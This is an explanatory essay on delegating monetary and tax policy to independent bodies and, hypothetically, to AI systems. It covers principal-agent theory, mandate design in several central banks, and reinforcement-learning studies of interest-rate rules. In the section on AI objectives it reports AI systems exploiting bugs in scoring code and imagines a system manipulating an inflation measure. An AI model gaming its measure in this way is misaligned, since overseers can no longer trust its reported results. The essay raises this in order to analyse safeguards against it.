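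### Rewarding the task with a measure

Suppose a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect the teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that the opponents can be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

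Earlier theories mostly treated the agent as having one task, so a reward only had to make the agent work harder. An agent with several tasks also chooses how to divide time between them, and a reward for one task draws time away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some amount of work for a fixed wage and, up to that amount, do not mind which task they do.

Suppose a central banker will work 10 hours a day for a fixed salary and will divide the time between two tasks as the legislature asks. One task is controlling inflation, which everyone can measure. The other is finding weaknesses in commercial banks, which outsiders cannot judge until a bank fails. If both tasks are vital, we can represent the value of a day's work as the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so the best split is five hours each.

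Now suppose the legislature pays a bonus for controlling inflation. The banker works 12 hours because the extra hours earn money, but spends all 12 on inflation because an hour spent on bank safety earns nothing.

| Pay | Hours on inflation | Hours on bank safety | Value if both tasks are vital | Value if every hour is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Bonus for controlling inflation | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

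The bonus makes the banker work more, but if both tasks are vital, neglecting the banks makes that work worthless. In the last column, good inflation control can make up for neglected banks, so the bonus might be worth paying. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when one task is vital and nobody can measure it, the best contract has no bonus.

They also found that employers can give one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and give the rest to another. Tucker's proposal for separate committees on interest rates and bank supervision would have a similar effect. Employers can also restrict what an agent does instead of paying for results.

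### Why one mission is easier to judge

Central bankers rarely receive bonuses, but they care about their reputations and their next jobs. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998) modelled government officials with these motives and found that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives. The problem is worse when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is really pursuing.

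A simple calculation, separate from their model, illustrates the problem. Suppose a skilled central banker meets any given goal in 80 percent of years and an unskilled one in 50 percent. With a single goal, their success rates differ by 30 percentage points. Now suppose each has two goals, inflation and employment, and can say afterwards which one mattered that year. If the results are independent, the skilled banker can point to a success in 96 percent of years and the unskilled one in 75 percent. This narrows the difference to 21 points, so success is weaker evidence of skill and officials gain less by working for it.

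This particular problem would disappear if outsiders knew in advance how much each goal counted, because they could then judge the banker on both results. But in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, Tirole (2023) reports that adding tasks typically reduces an agency's total effort even when expectations are clear. He also warns that an agency without extra staff may neglect its main task, especially if politicians who can influence its leaders' careers care more about the new task.

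Tirole accepts that a narrow mission can fail in unforeseen circumstances, and he thinks central banks were right to go beyond their usual methods in the banking and euro crises. A legislature that wants this flexibility has to accept that the bank's performance will be harder to judge.

### The wording of real mandates

The law gives most large central banks several goals, but usually only inflation has a numerical target. The banks differ mainly in whether the law ranks their goals and in who interprets the less precise ones.

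| Central bank | Goals in law | Ranking | Who gives the wider goals their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Price stability; support for the EU's general economic policies | Price stability first | The ECB |
| Federal Reserve | Maximum employment; stable prices; moderate long-term interest rates | None | The rate-setting committee |
| Bank of England | Price stability; support for the government's economic policy | Price stability first | The Treasury, in its yearly remit letter |
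| Reserve Bank of New Zealand, April 2019 to December 2023 | Price stability; maximum sustainable employment | None | The minister's remit, then the bank's committee |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand, since December 2023 | Price stability | Only one goal | No wider goal |

The ECB's secondary objective is very broad. Van 't Klooster points out that the EU's aims include peace and "cultural and linguistic diversity". The ECB also chose its own definition of price stability, announcing it as inflation below 2 percent in 1998 and as below, but close to, 2 percent in 2003. The Fed has a numerical inflation target but treats maximum employment as changing over time, so its committee debates it at individual meetings.

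In Britain, an elected minister helps define the central bank's mandate. The Treasury's yearly letter to the Bank of England sets the inflation target and describes the government economic policy that the Bank should support. In March 2021, for example, the letter added the transition to net zero carbon emissions to that policy.

The Fed and the ECB behave more alike than their laws suggest. Van 't Klooster describes how both interpret their mandates as calling for flexible inflation targeting. They aim to keep inflation low over a few years and tolerate temporary misses when correcting them quickly would eliminate too many jobs.

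### New Zealand adds a goal and removes it

New Zealand's 1989 law gave its central bank a single objective, price stability. In 2018, a Labour-led government added employment, at first through its agreement with the incoming governor, Adrian Orr. The agreement took effect on 27 March, while the law still put price stability first. Parliament then passed the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018*, which made employment a legal objective and gave decisions on interest rates to a committee instead of the governor alone.

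These changes took effect on 1 April 2019. The committee's first remit, which the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2019) published that February, required it to keep inflation between 1 and 3 percent, with a focus on 2 percent, and to support maximum sustainable employment. The employment goal had no numerical target. Scoop's *McDermott says RBNZ limited in its ability to influence underlying employment trends* reports that a senior official at the bank thought this was helpful, because no single indicator fully captures sustainable employment.

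Inflation was well above the target from June 2021. The National and ACT parties campaigned in the 2023 election on removing the employment goal, and the new government made this its first bill. Parliament passed the bill under urgency on 13 December. It became law on 19 December and took effect the next day.

The New Zealand Government's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Bill* (2023) gave the official reason for ending the dual mandate as clarity for the bank, financial markets and the public. The government hoped that people would expect lower inflation, so the bank would not have to act as forcefully to reduce it. In Scoop's *Government Renews RBNZ Focus On Inflation*, the government called the dual mandate "a mistake" because it did not rank the two goals. Finance minister Nicola Willis argued that focusing on prices was also the best way to achieve steady employment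 growth over time.

The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023) recommended keeping the law and issuing a new remit that ranked price stability above employment. The Treasury worried that changing the law would make future governments more willing to change it again, and it thought a stable law supported confidence in the bank's independence. The Reserve Bank had also recommended ranking the goals.

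Another reason officials wanted to put inflation first was that full employment is hard to measure. A bank that gives employment equal weight is therefore more likely to make mistakes because of poor estimates. The remit officials proposed would have reduced this risk without changing the law.

### Do single and dual mandates lead to different results?

New Zealand's experience provides little evidence that the employment goal affected inflation. The Reserve Bank said the dual mandate had made no material difference to its decisions, and its review of 2017 to 2022 found that the two goals had never conflicted. When inflation was likely to be low, employment was not above its sustainable level, so both goals were reasons to lower interest rates, or at least not to raise them. When inflationary pressure was strong, the bank judged employment to be too high, so both goals were reasons to raise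 rates.

This evidence has weaknesses, because the bank was reviewing its own decisions and its estimates of sustainable employment relied partly on judgment. The Treasury also thought the employment goal might have made people doubt the bank's willingness to fight inflation, even if it did not affect the bank's decisions.

Narrow and broad mandates should differ most when a shock raises prices and destroys jobs at the same time. In the earlier model, a banker who cared only about inflation let output fall further after such a shock than society would like. New Zealand's review found no such conflict between the inflation and employment goals, so we cannot learn from it how the employment goal would have affected policy during one.

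The Bank of England and the Bundesbank made different choices when price stability conflicted with employment. After the Brexit vote in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. Van 't Klooster reports that the bank accepted the higher inflation because raising interest rates enough to prevent it would have added 250,000 people to unemployment. The Bundesbank refused to let inflation rise after German reunification and caused a deep recession. Both banks' mandates gave priority to price stability, so the order of the goals did not settle how many jobs to sacrifice. But the economies and the sizes of the shocks differed, so the cases do not show how much the wording of the mandates mattered.

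### House prices and climate change

House prices rose rapidly in New Zealand during the pandemic. On 25 February 2021, the government announced that the rate-setting committee would have to assess how its decisions affected the government's policy of supporting "more sustainable house prices". The New Zealand Government's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Replacement of Remit for Monetary Policy Committee)* (2021) put this duty into effect from 1 March, without changing the committee's inflation and employment targets.

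The argument for the duty was that interest rates affect house prices even if the central bank is not asked to consider house prices. The finance minister, Grant Robertson, said the committee could still decide whether and how to take housing into account, as long as it regularly explained its assessment. Newshub's *Housing crisis* (2021) reports that the bank had objected that the change could make monetary policy less effective. The bank preferred to deal with housing through its regulation of commercial banks, and the government separately instructed it to consider housing there too.

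The bank's worry is clear in a case where consumer prices rise by 2 percent a year and house prices by 20 percent. An interest rate high enough to stop the housing boom would push inflation below its target and put people out of work. A duty to report on house prices avoids this conflict, since the bank can acknowledge the effect without trying to prevent it. But the duty gives first-time buyers no assurance that interest rates will change.

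People disagree about whether central banks should use their lending and bond purchases to help reduce emissions. Supporters have a legal argument for the ECB, since its secondary objective already covers the environment. They also argue that ignoring climate change is not neutral. Carbon-intensive firms already have generous access to capital markets, and central banks reproduce that advantage when they buy bonds in proportion to what the market offers, as they usually try to do.

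Van 't Klooster adds that a narrow mandate can make a bank's public reasoning worse. Central bankers who want to discuss the effects of policy on inequality have to present them as effects on price stability, because that is the goal the law recognises. He wants elected governments to write broader mandates and explain how to weigh the goals against each other.

Tirole has several objections to green central banks:

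- Elected politicians have not given central banks a clear democratic mandate to fight climate change. He finds it "bizarre" that governments refuse to set an adequate carbon price and then ask a central bank to act.
- Central banks lack the staff to check firms' claims about emissions and an agreed method for deciding what counts as green.
- If ministries, central banks and competition authorities all have responsibility for the climate, voters cannot tell who is to blame for failure.

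He also argues that other tools work better, and that relaxing safety rules for green lending could cause a new financial crisis. But he supports including climate risks in stress tests, because protecting banks from losses is already part of the central bank's job. He accepts that reasonable people might want the central bank to fight climate change as a last resort.

The legal argument for a green ECB shows that the environment is a legitimate concern for the bank but leaves it to choose how to respond, as Monnet observed of the ECB's mandate. Van 't Klooster notes that a few days after Joe Biden's election, the Fed announced it would join an international network of green central banks. The Fed left in January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office. These moves might reassure people who want central banks to follow elected governments, but a goal that changes with the government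 is not the kind of settled goal that Tucker had in mind.

The British arrangement deals with Tirole's first objection better, because an elected minister says publicly each year which wider policies the Bank should support. It does not make the Bank any better at judging whether a company is green, and a bank that has to consider several policies is still harder to hold to account than one with a single target.

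### Narrow and broad objectives for an AI system

A narrow objective would make an AI system easier to audit. If the legislature told it to keep inflation at 2 percent, anyone could compare the result with the target. But the system might find a way to improve the inflation figure without controlling inflation itself. In June 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that recent systems had earned impossibly high scores on some tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem.

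After reunification, the Bundesbank fought inflation honestly, as its mandate required, but Germans lost jobs as a result, and the inflation rate did not reflect those losses. These losses can be large. Van 't Klooster cites an estimate that raising the Fed's interest rate by one percentage point reduces industrial production by 4.3 percent over two years, although other researchers question the size of such effects. An AI system could cause the same kind of harm while reporting every figure honestly.

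Preventing the two failures requires different safeguards. To stop a system from manipulating the measure, the government could have an independent statistics office calculate inflation and give the system no control over the data. The government could also limit the system to setting the interest rate, because a system that could change bank regulations as well would have more ways to affect the index without lowering the cost of living, such as encouraging a boom in assets that the index leaves out. These safeguards would not prevent a system from causing a recession without manipulating the measure, so the legislature would also have to include employment in the objective or restrict how fast the system could raise rates.

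Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests dividing the tasks, with an AI system setting interest rates and people supervising banks. This would work best if the tasks didn't affect each other, but low interest rates encourage borrowing, which can make banks less safe. The system could therefore meet its own target while undermining the supervisors' work.

Their case for a fixed salary is harder to apply to an AI system. It assumes an agent who will do useful work without a bonus and follow instructions about how to divide the time. A system that simply optimises a formula won't do other work, so if the formula leaves out bank safety, the system will consider bank safety only when it affects inflation. A system trained to follow instructions more generally might be closer to the salaried official, but its overseers would have to check whether it was actually working on the other tasks.

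Ranking the goals, as British law does, would also need care. Human central bankers do not take "price stability first" to mean causing mass unemployment to correct a tiny miss in inflation. A machine that followed the ranking literally might accept any loss of jobs to bring inflation 0.01 points closer to its target. It would consider employment only when two policies gave exactly the same inflation.

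The legislature could instead tell the system to keep inflation between 1 and 3 percent and, within that range, to make employment as high as possible. But the inflation bias would then push inflation to 3 percent and keep it there, with no lasting gain in jobs. New Zealand's remit avoided this by requiring the committee to focus on the midpoint, but it relied on people to understand how much that requirement should matter when jobs were at risk.

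A broad objective without weights would leave the system to decide how many jobs to give up for lower inflation and how much inflation to accept for lower emissions. The legislature could set the weights, but New Zealand's parties could not agree on whether employment belonged in the mandate, and weights for a tax system would be more contentious.

An AI system could keep a narrow objective but have a duty to report, like the one New Zealand introduced for house prices. Before each decision, it would publish the expected effects on employment, house prices and emissions. Legislators could then see some of the costs that the inflation target leaves out and change the mandate if they found those costs unacceptable. Independent economists would have to check the estimates, because a system judged only on inflation would have no incentive to forecast the other effects accurately.

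## Why taxation and redistribution stayed with elected politicians

Dozens of legislatures have given up control of interest rates but still vote on taxes. In 1997 Alan Blinder, who had recently left the Fed, asked whether that division of labour made sense.

### An independent tax authority

Blinder had worked in the White House before he joined the Fed. In his 1997 *Foreign Affairs* essay *Is Government Too Political?*, he recalled that White House discussions of which option was best for the public soon turned to which interest groups would support it. At the Fed, he wrote, people argued about economics and rarely mentioned parties or lobbies. He favored leaving monetary policy to a body like the Fed because the work is technical, its effects take a long time to appear, and the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefit.

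He then realised that all three reasons apply to taxes. A change in the tax code may take years to have its full effect, and in the meantime households and firms bear the cost of rearranging their affairs. Members of Congress often lack the expertise to judge the details.

An important difference he found was that an interest rate affects the whole economy, while a tax break goes to an identifiable group. But he wasn't sure whether this favoured experts or politicians. Interest groups do the most damage to decisions that benefit particular groups, which is a reason to give them to experts, but these decisions also depend on who ought to win and lose, which is a reason to leave them to politicians.

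Blinder described an independent federal tax authority, though he did not quite recommend it. The president would appoint its members for fixed terms and could remove them only for cause. They would have to explain their reasoning in more detail than the Fed did. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, whether to encourage things like saving and home ownership, and how much to redistribute. It could then give the authority limited powers of its own, or have it design a complete package, which Congress would accept or reject. He thought this would make politicians more accountable, because they would have to state goals that the existing tax code left implicit and inconsistent. The Business Council of Australia made a similar proposal in 1999.

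Berman and McNamara accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing in *Bank on Democracy* that monetary policy is "not that distinctive" and so needs no special treatment. To choose between these conclusions, we need to know whether monetary and tax policy differ in a way that matters for delegation.

### Why firms doubt a promise about taxes

Taxation and monetary policy both require governments to keep promises, so that need does not explain why elected politicians kept control of taxation. Suppose a country's firms would earn $100 million a year if they expected no tax on profits. For each percentage point of tax they expect, they build fewer factories and earn $1 million less. The government promises a 20 percent tax but could take as much as 80 percent once the factories exist.

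| What happens | Expected tax | Actual tax | Profits before tax | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms believe the promise and the government keeps it | 20% | 20% | $80 million | $16 million |
| Firms believe the promise and the government breaks it | 20% | 80% | $80 million | $64 million |
| Nobody believes the promise | 80% | 80% | $20 million | $16 million |

The government quadruples its revenue by breaking its promise and loses no factories that year. Firms that foresee this build only a quarter as much, and the government collects the same $16 million it would have collected by keeping its promise. An authority that could hold the tax at 20 percent would leave firms much better off without losing revenue.

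People seem to discount such promises. According to a comment on another paper by Blinder, published by the Kansas City Fed (1982), people know that "permanent" tax cuts often turn out to be temporary.

Legislatures provide some protection, because they usually have to vote publicly before a government can raise a tax. But a delay long enough to protect workers, who renegotiate their wages every year or two, does little for the owner of a factory that will last thirty years, because the owner cannot undo the decision to build it. If anything, the commitment argument is stronger for taxes on capital than for interest rates.

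### Which tasks voters should give away

The economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini noticed that governments have many problems keeping promises about taxes and spending, yet rarely delegate either. Their paper *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) compares an official and a politician who differ only in what they want. Each one's result depends on ability, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the result. The official wants other people to think highly of her ability, because her reputation affects her career. The politician wants to be re-elected, which requires only a result good enough to beat what voters would expect from a challenger.

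The table applies their formulas to an example in which luck has a standard deviation of 1 and the cost of effort is half the square of effort. The standard deviation measures how much results or abilities typically vary.

| How widely ability varies | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Little (0.5) | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| As much as luck (1) | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| A lot (2) | 0.80 | 0.18 |

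When ability varies a lot, outsiders take a good result as evidence of skill, so an official works hard to produce one. A politician has less reason to work hard, because the election depends mostly on his ability. Voters should therefore give officials the difficult technical tasks, such as setting interest rates, where ability is likely to vary most, and leave politicians the tasks that mainly need effort.

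The model treats redistribution separately. Suppose a politician produces a cake and divides it among three voters. He needs two votes, so he gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. Those two expect him to do the same again, but they cannot tell whether a challenger would include them. If a typical challenger would produce a cake of 12, each voter can expect an average of 4 from switching. The incumbent can match that with a cake of 8, so control over redistribution lets him do a worse job and keep his seat.

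Voters who do not yet know which group they will belong to would prefer an official with firm instructions to divide the cake equally. If nobody can write such instructions and the official might divide it arbitrarily, cautious voters are better off with the politician, who has to include at least two of the three groups. But the politician wants to keep the task in either case. On this account, redistribution stayed in politics because it helps politicians win, rather than because of voters' interests.

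In a longer, earlier draft of their theory, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) give voters better reasons to leave redistribution to politicians. An official works towards a goal written in advance, while a politician has to respond when voters' priorities change. Politicians can also compensate losers. Suppose a motorway is worth $100 million to a region but reduces the value of nearby homes by $30 million. An official judged on the total gain would build it and pay the homeowners nothing, because compensation does not change the total. A politician who needs the homeowners' votes can pay them out of the gain. The law could require the official to pay compensation too, but it would have to specify in advance who counts as a loser from each project.

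Lobbying, however, is a reason to delegate to independent officials. A company can legally contribute to a politician's campaign, but it would have to bribe an official, so officials are harder to influence with money in countries with effective courts. The draft concludes that independent officials suit the regulation of public utilities and even detailed tax provisions, but that taking the welfare state out of politics would be risky. The published sequel, Alesina and Tabellini (2008), keeps the same broad division.

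Unelected officials rarely redistribute money, but India's Finance Commission, a non-political body, shares revenue among the states according to criteria such as relative poverty. Alesina and Tabellini cite a comparison in which its transfers matched stated aims of fairness better than those of a second commission made up of politicians. However, elected governments still decide what taxes to raise, and the commission divides money between states, not households.

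### What near-cases reveal

The theory leaves several possible reasons why taxes stayed with politicians. People may disagree on the goal, or it may be too obvious who loses. Lobbies may prefer decision-makers they can influence, and politicians may want to keep control. History may also play a part, since parliaments fought for centuries for the right to approve taxes.

History cannot fully explain why taxation stayed with elected politicians, since the US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and the power to coin money and regulate its value in the same list, and Congress delegated only the second. Politicians can aim a tax break at a chosen group, which they cannot do with an interest rate. Brookings (2016) notes that lawmakers who delegate monetary policy also prevent their opponents from stimulating the economy once in power, and gain someone else to blame when things go wrong.

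Most governments have gone no further in delegating tax policy than creating a fiscal council. Britain's government set up the Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010 to produce the official forecasts of revenue, spending and borrowing, and to judge whether ministers are likely to meet their own targets. The law does not let it examine alternative policies, so it can report that a tax cut would increase the national debt but cannot suggest a better tax. It can only advise ministers, as the Bank of England did on interest rates before 1997.

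In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. Investors sold government bonds, and ministers abandoned most of the cuts within weeks. The missing forecast was only one of the causes, because pension funds that had to sell bonds quickly pushed prices down further. The episode still suggests that a government can face consequences for ignoring an adviser that has no power over taxes.

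Congress gave a non-partisan commission the job of choosing which military bases to close, because members had blocked one another's closures. The commission's list took effect unless Congress rejected it as a whole. Blinder regarded this as a success and thought politicians were sometimes eager to give up power over "the apportionment of pain". Congress used commissions in five rounds of closures between 1988 and 2005, but refused the Pentagon's later requests for another round.

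Health policy produced the closest imitation of a central bank. In 2008 Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader of the Senate, proposed a Federal Health Board modelled on the Fed. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a narrower body, the Independent Payment Advisory Board, to restrain spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017), the board's 15 members would have had to propose cuts if official projections showed spending per patient growing faster than a target. The cuts would have taken effect automatically unless Congress found equal savings, and the Senate would have needed 60 votes to consider a plan that saved less.

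The Affordable Care Act did not allow the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) to ration care, raise revenue or premiums, restrict benefits or change who was eligible. Congress kept the choices that would have hurt patients most directly, as a careful delegator might. But this meant that most savings had to come from what Medicare paid doctors and other providers, who were well organised. The American Society of Anesthesiologists, which welcomed the board's repeal, objected to "15 non-elected and unaccountable appointees" and complained that some other providers, including hospitals, were exempt until 2020 (ASA, 2018). AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) describes medical opposition as almost universal. John McDonough, who helped draft the act, said that opponents of its cost controls were "groups that would have faced the sharp end of those measures" (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health,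 *Several ACA cost-check measures repealed, delayed*).

Medicare's Independent Payment Advisory Board never met. Medicare spending grew too slowly to trigger it, no president nominated any members, and Congress abolished it in February 2018. The Congressional Budget Office had expected it to save only about $60 a year per patient between 2015 and 2019, when average spending was above $13,000.

The board's failure counts against some of the explanations. Its goal was a number already set in law, so disagreement about goals cannot be the main reason it failed. The history of parliaments and taxes explains little here either, because the board had no power to tax. Visible losers and lobbying fit the case better. Alesina and Tabellini's theory favours delegation when a narrow group has a lot at stake, but such a group also has the strongest motive to get the delegate abolished.

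Party politics is a competing explanation. Many Republicans wanted to repeal the whole Affordable Care Act, and the Republican-controlled House exempted itself from the board's special procedures in 2013, 2015 and 2017.

The base-closure commissions also had visible losers, but they were easier to outvote. Most members of Congress had no threatened base in their district, so a majority could accept the list. Every district has doctors, however. Each commission also disbanded after finishing its list, while the board was meant to be permanent. A tax authority would also be permanent and have losers in every district, and unlike the board it would affect nearly every voter directly.

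### Dietsch's dilemma

These explanations assume that central banks stay out of redistribution and leave the government to correct any unfairness through taxes and benefits. The philosopher Peter Dietsch thinks this no longer describes what central banks do. Dietsch (2019), in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, considers the rule that independent agencies should not make choices about distribution, which Tucker and others defend. His argument runs as follows:

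1. If an independent agency may not trade one group's interests against another's, it may not run policies with significant distributive consequences.
2. Monetary policy now has such consequences.
3. So a country must either end its central bank's independence or give up the rule.

Dietsch (2020), in *Legitimacy Challenges to Central Banks*, argues that the distributive effects of central bank policy threaten a bank's legitimacy even when nobody intends them. He wants to preserve independence while keeping these effects in check, so he looks for arrangements that would manage the tension between the two.

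The evidence for his second premise is mixed. Bunn, Pugh and Yeates, economists at the Bank of England, studied the bank's low interest rates and asset purchases between 2008 and 2014. They found little effect on standard measures of inequality, because richer and poorer households gained by broadly similar percentages. But richer households gained far more in pounds. If a policy raises everyone's wealth by 10 percent, a household with £10,000 gains £1,000 and one with £1 million gains £100,000. Standard measures of inequality stay the same, but the gap between the two households grows by £99,000.

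Monetary policy also affects inequality through jobs. Coibion and colleagues found in *Innocent Bystanders?* that raising interest rates in the United States increased inequality in earnings, income and spending. Buying assets may therefore help the owners of shares and houses while also keeping poorer people in work. A 2019 survey by Colciago, Samarina and de Haan found no clear overall answer on how monetary policy affects inequality. The evidence that monetary policy has distributive effects is stronger than the evidence that it favours the rich.

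Dietsch's premise depends only on the weaker claim, but Tucker can still deny the first premise by distinguishing distributive choices from distributive effects. *Distributive Justice, Political Legitimacy, and Independent Central Banks* (2024) gives another answer, treating independence as a matter of degree, so that a bank keeps only as much of it as economic efficiency requires.

Redistribution is a side effect of interest rates but one of the main purposes of taxes. This difference counts against using the dilemma to argue that, because democracies already let unelected bodies redistribute, the old rule should not stand in the way of AI tax design. A legislature that dislikes the side effect can offset it by changing taxes. If it had also delegated taxes, it would have given up its main tool for correcting the results.

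### Delegating only the calculation

Researchers have already trained AI systems to propose tax schedules in simulated economies, but taxation is the part of economic policy that elected governments have been least willing to delegate. Better calculation would not settle who should lose from a tax policy, or persuade politicians to give up a way of winning votes.

The best reply to this is a version of Blinder's proposal, in which politicians set the objective and the AI system only calculates the tax schedule. The system would be instructed to act as Alesina and Tabellini's fair official, and it would have no career to protect or campaign to finance. Lobbyists could still try to influence the objective or the engineers, but they would have fewer chances to get a tax break hidden in a long bill.

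The calculation would still involve judgments that affect who gains. Suppose the legislature decides that a dollar to a poor household counts as much as $1.50 to a rich one, and the system evaluates a tax change that costs rich households $100. If they respond by working a little less, so that $70 reaches poor households, the benefit is worth $105 and the system recommends the change. If only $60 reaches them, the benefit is worth $90 and the system rejects it. The legislature's values are the same in both cases, but the result depends on an estimate of how people respond to taxes. Economists have disagreed about such estimates for decades.

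Disagreement over the estimates is not a decisive objection, because legislators already rely on contested estimates from their own staff. A fiscal council could publish the range of plausible estimates, and the AI system could show how its tax schedule would change across that range.

The system could also compensate losers better than the official in the motorway example, because the schedule it designed would include payments to households. It could combine a higher fuel tax with a cash payment to each income group. But a rural nurse who drives forty miles to work would still lose out unless the data showed how far she drove. At present, she can complain to a legislator who wants her vote.

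The legislature would also have to approve the result. Blinder suggested a yes-or-no vote on the whole package, because amendments would let interest groups undo it piece by piece. Such a vote gives considerable power to whoever writes the package. Suppose the top tax rate is 30 percent and most legislators would prefer 40. If they judge a rate by its distance from 40, they would accept any proposal between 30 and 50. A system whose objective was slightly wrong could propose 49 percent and win the vote, although most members wanted a lower rate.

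Allowing amendments would remove this advantage but bring back the bargaining that Blinder wanted to avoid. Alternatively, the system could publish the schedule implied by the legislature's stated goals, and legislators could pass whatever they liked as long as they explained the differences. The Fed bill that the House passed in 2015 took the same approach to interest rates. Politicians would keep control over taxes but find it harder to hide which groups they had favoured.

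## How AI systems perform when they set interest rates and taxes

People who propose letting an AI system calculate a tax schedule or an interest rate assume that it would do the job well. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some put a system in charge of a simulated economy and measure how close it keeps inflation and output to their targets, or how well off the simulated people are. Others compare its decisions with those of a real committee. The first test is reliable only if the simulation is accurate, and the second gives a system a better score for repeating the committee's mistakes.

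### Learning an interest-rate rule by trial and error

Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, trained a program to set American interest rates. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one and gradually comes to favour those that score well. Because the program could not practise on the real economy, Hinterlang and Tänzer first estimated how inflation and output respond to interest rates, using 80 quarters of data from 1987 to 2007. They made one estimate with linear equations and another with a small neural network, which can represent relationships that change with the state of the economy.

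The program then set the interest rate in this simulated economy, quarter by quarter. It did not know the equations and learned only from its score, which fell as this loss rose:

loss = ½ × (inflation − 2)² + ½ × (output gap)²

If inflation is 3 percent and output is 2 percent below normal, the loss is 0.5 + 2, or 2.5. After training their AI system, Hinterlang and Tänzer replayed the years from 1987 to 2007, using different rules to set interest rates. They also ran the simpler rules in eleven models of the economy that other researchers had built. The last column of the table shows how much inflation and output varied in those models, on average, compared with Taylor's formula.

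| Who sets the rate | Loss in the neural-network economy | Variation in eleven other models (Taylor's formula = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The Fed's actual decisions | 1.91 | – |
| Taylor's formula | 7.36 | 1.00 |
| Taylor's formula, stronger response to inflation | 4.41 | 0.85 |
| Taylor's formula, double response to output | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Learned rule using current figures | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Learned rule that also uses last quarter's figures | 1.24 | 0.81 |
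| Learned neural-network rule using current figures | 1.04 | Not tested |

Hinterlang and Tänzer report that, compared with what the Fed did, the simpler learned rules cut the loss by over 35 percent and the neural-network rules by over 43 percent. The best existing formula scored 1.29, and the simpler learned rules improved on it by only 4 to 9 percent. The comparison with the Fed also favors every rule in the table, because the rules used economists' later estimates of the output gap, while officials had to act on early figures.

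Taylor's formula did badly in the neural-network economy because a higher interest rate there raises inflation when output is below normal. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that the network learned this relationship from the 1990s, when inflation fell as the economy recovered, partly because computers were getting cheaper. If so, the relationship is not a real effect of interest rates, and the learned rules scored well partly by exploiting the network's error. In the economy with linear equations, the best learned rule had a loss of 1.80, against 1.96 for Taylor's formula and 1.91 for the Fed.

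The eleven other models are a better test because the program had never practised on them. There, the simpler learned rule that had scored best in its own economy did worse than Taylor's formula. The rule that also used last quarter's figures did better, with 19 percent less variation, but a stronger response to inflation in Taylor's formula achieved nearly as much. This learned rule is also easy to read:

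interest rate = 0.24 + 0.66 × inflation + 1.05 × last quarter's inflation + 0.15 × output gap + 0.79 × last quarter's output gap

If inflation has been steady at 4 percent and output 1 percent above normal, the rule gives an interest rate of about 8 percent, compared with 7.5 percent under Taylor's formula. A legislature could publish such a rule, and anyone could check whether the central bank had followed it.

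The neural-network rules are harder to check. One prescribes lower interest rates when output is well above normal and inflation is above target, the reverse of what most economists would advise. Hinterlang and Tänzer think the program's training may never have included that combination. They also accept that a central bank would find such a rule harder to explain and might lose credibility by using it.

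### More advanced methods and different scores

In *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025) trained nine methods to set interest rates, using a linear model of the American economy fitted to data from 1955 to 2025. Each quarter, the basic versions could raise the rate by half a percentage point, cut it by the same amount or leave it unchanged.

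Wang and colleagues compared ways of setting interest rates in a simulated economy, and the simplest method did best. It divided the possible states of the economy into 1,512 boxes and learned a value for each move in each box. Its average loss per quarter was 11.27, against 12.43 for Taylor's formula and 12.44 for a neural network, which came second on the main measure. But results varied so much between simulated runs that the researchers call the gap between first and second negligible. Holding the interest rate constant did better than two of the learning methods. They conclude that such systems are not ready to guide monetary policy. They also point out that they trained and tested every method in the same model, so the ranking shows which one solved that model best and is little guide to how the methods would handle surprises.

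For a linear economy with a squared loss, economists can calculate the best rule directly if they know the equations, and have done so for decades. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is more useful when the economy is too complicated for that. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) finds that exact methods generally match or beat reinforcement learning wherever both are possible. Rawat also warns that reinforcement learning depends on accurate simulators and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong.

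The choice of score matters as much as the choice of method. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) describes a test in which a language model sets policy in six simulated economies, some of which also let it change aggregate government spending or taxes. The paper does not yet report the main results. In early trials with hand-picked actions, the same kind of decision could look good or bad depending on its size and on the weights in the score. With inflation high and output weak, a very small rate rise reduced the loss from 334 to 333 when the score stressed inflation. A rise ten times as large increased the loss from 369 to 378 under the standard weights.

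The harm from a rate rise shows up before the benefit, so an AI system judged over a few quarters may learn that doing nothing is safest. Dubey and colleagues call this an "inaction ravine". McCallum saw the same impatience in politicians, but in the AI system it comes from the length of the scoring period.

### A committee of language models

In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) tried to reproduce the decisions of the Fed's rate-setting committee using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model that newer models have long since surpassed. Twelve copies of the model played the committee's twelve voters. Each received a biography of the official it was playing, that person's recent speeches and policy leanings, and the economic figures available at the time.

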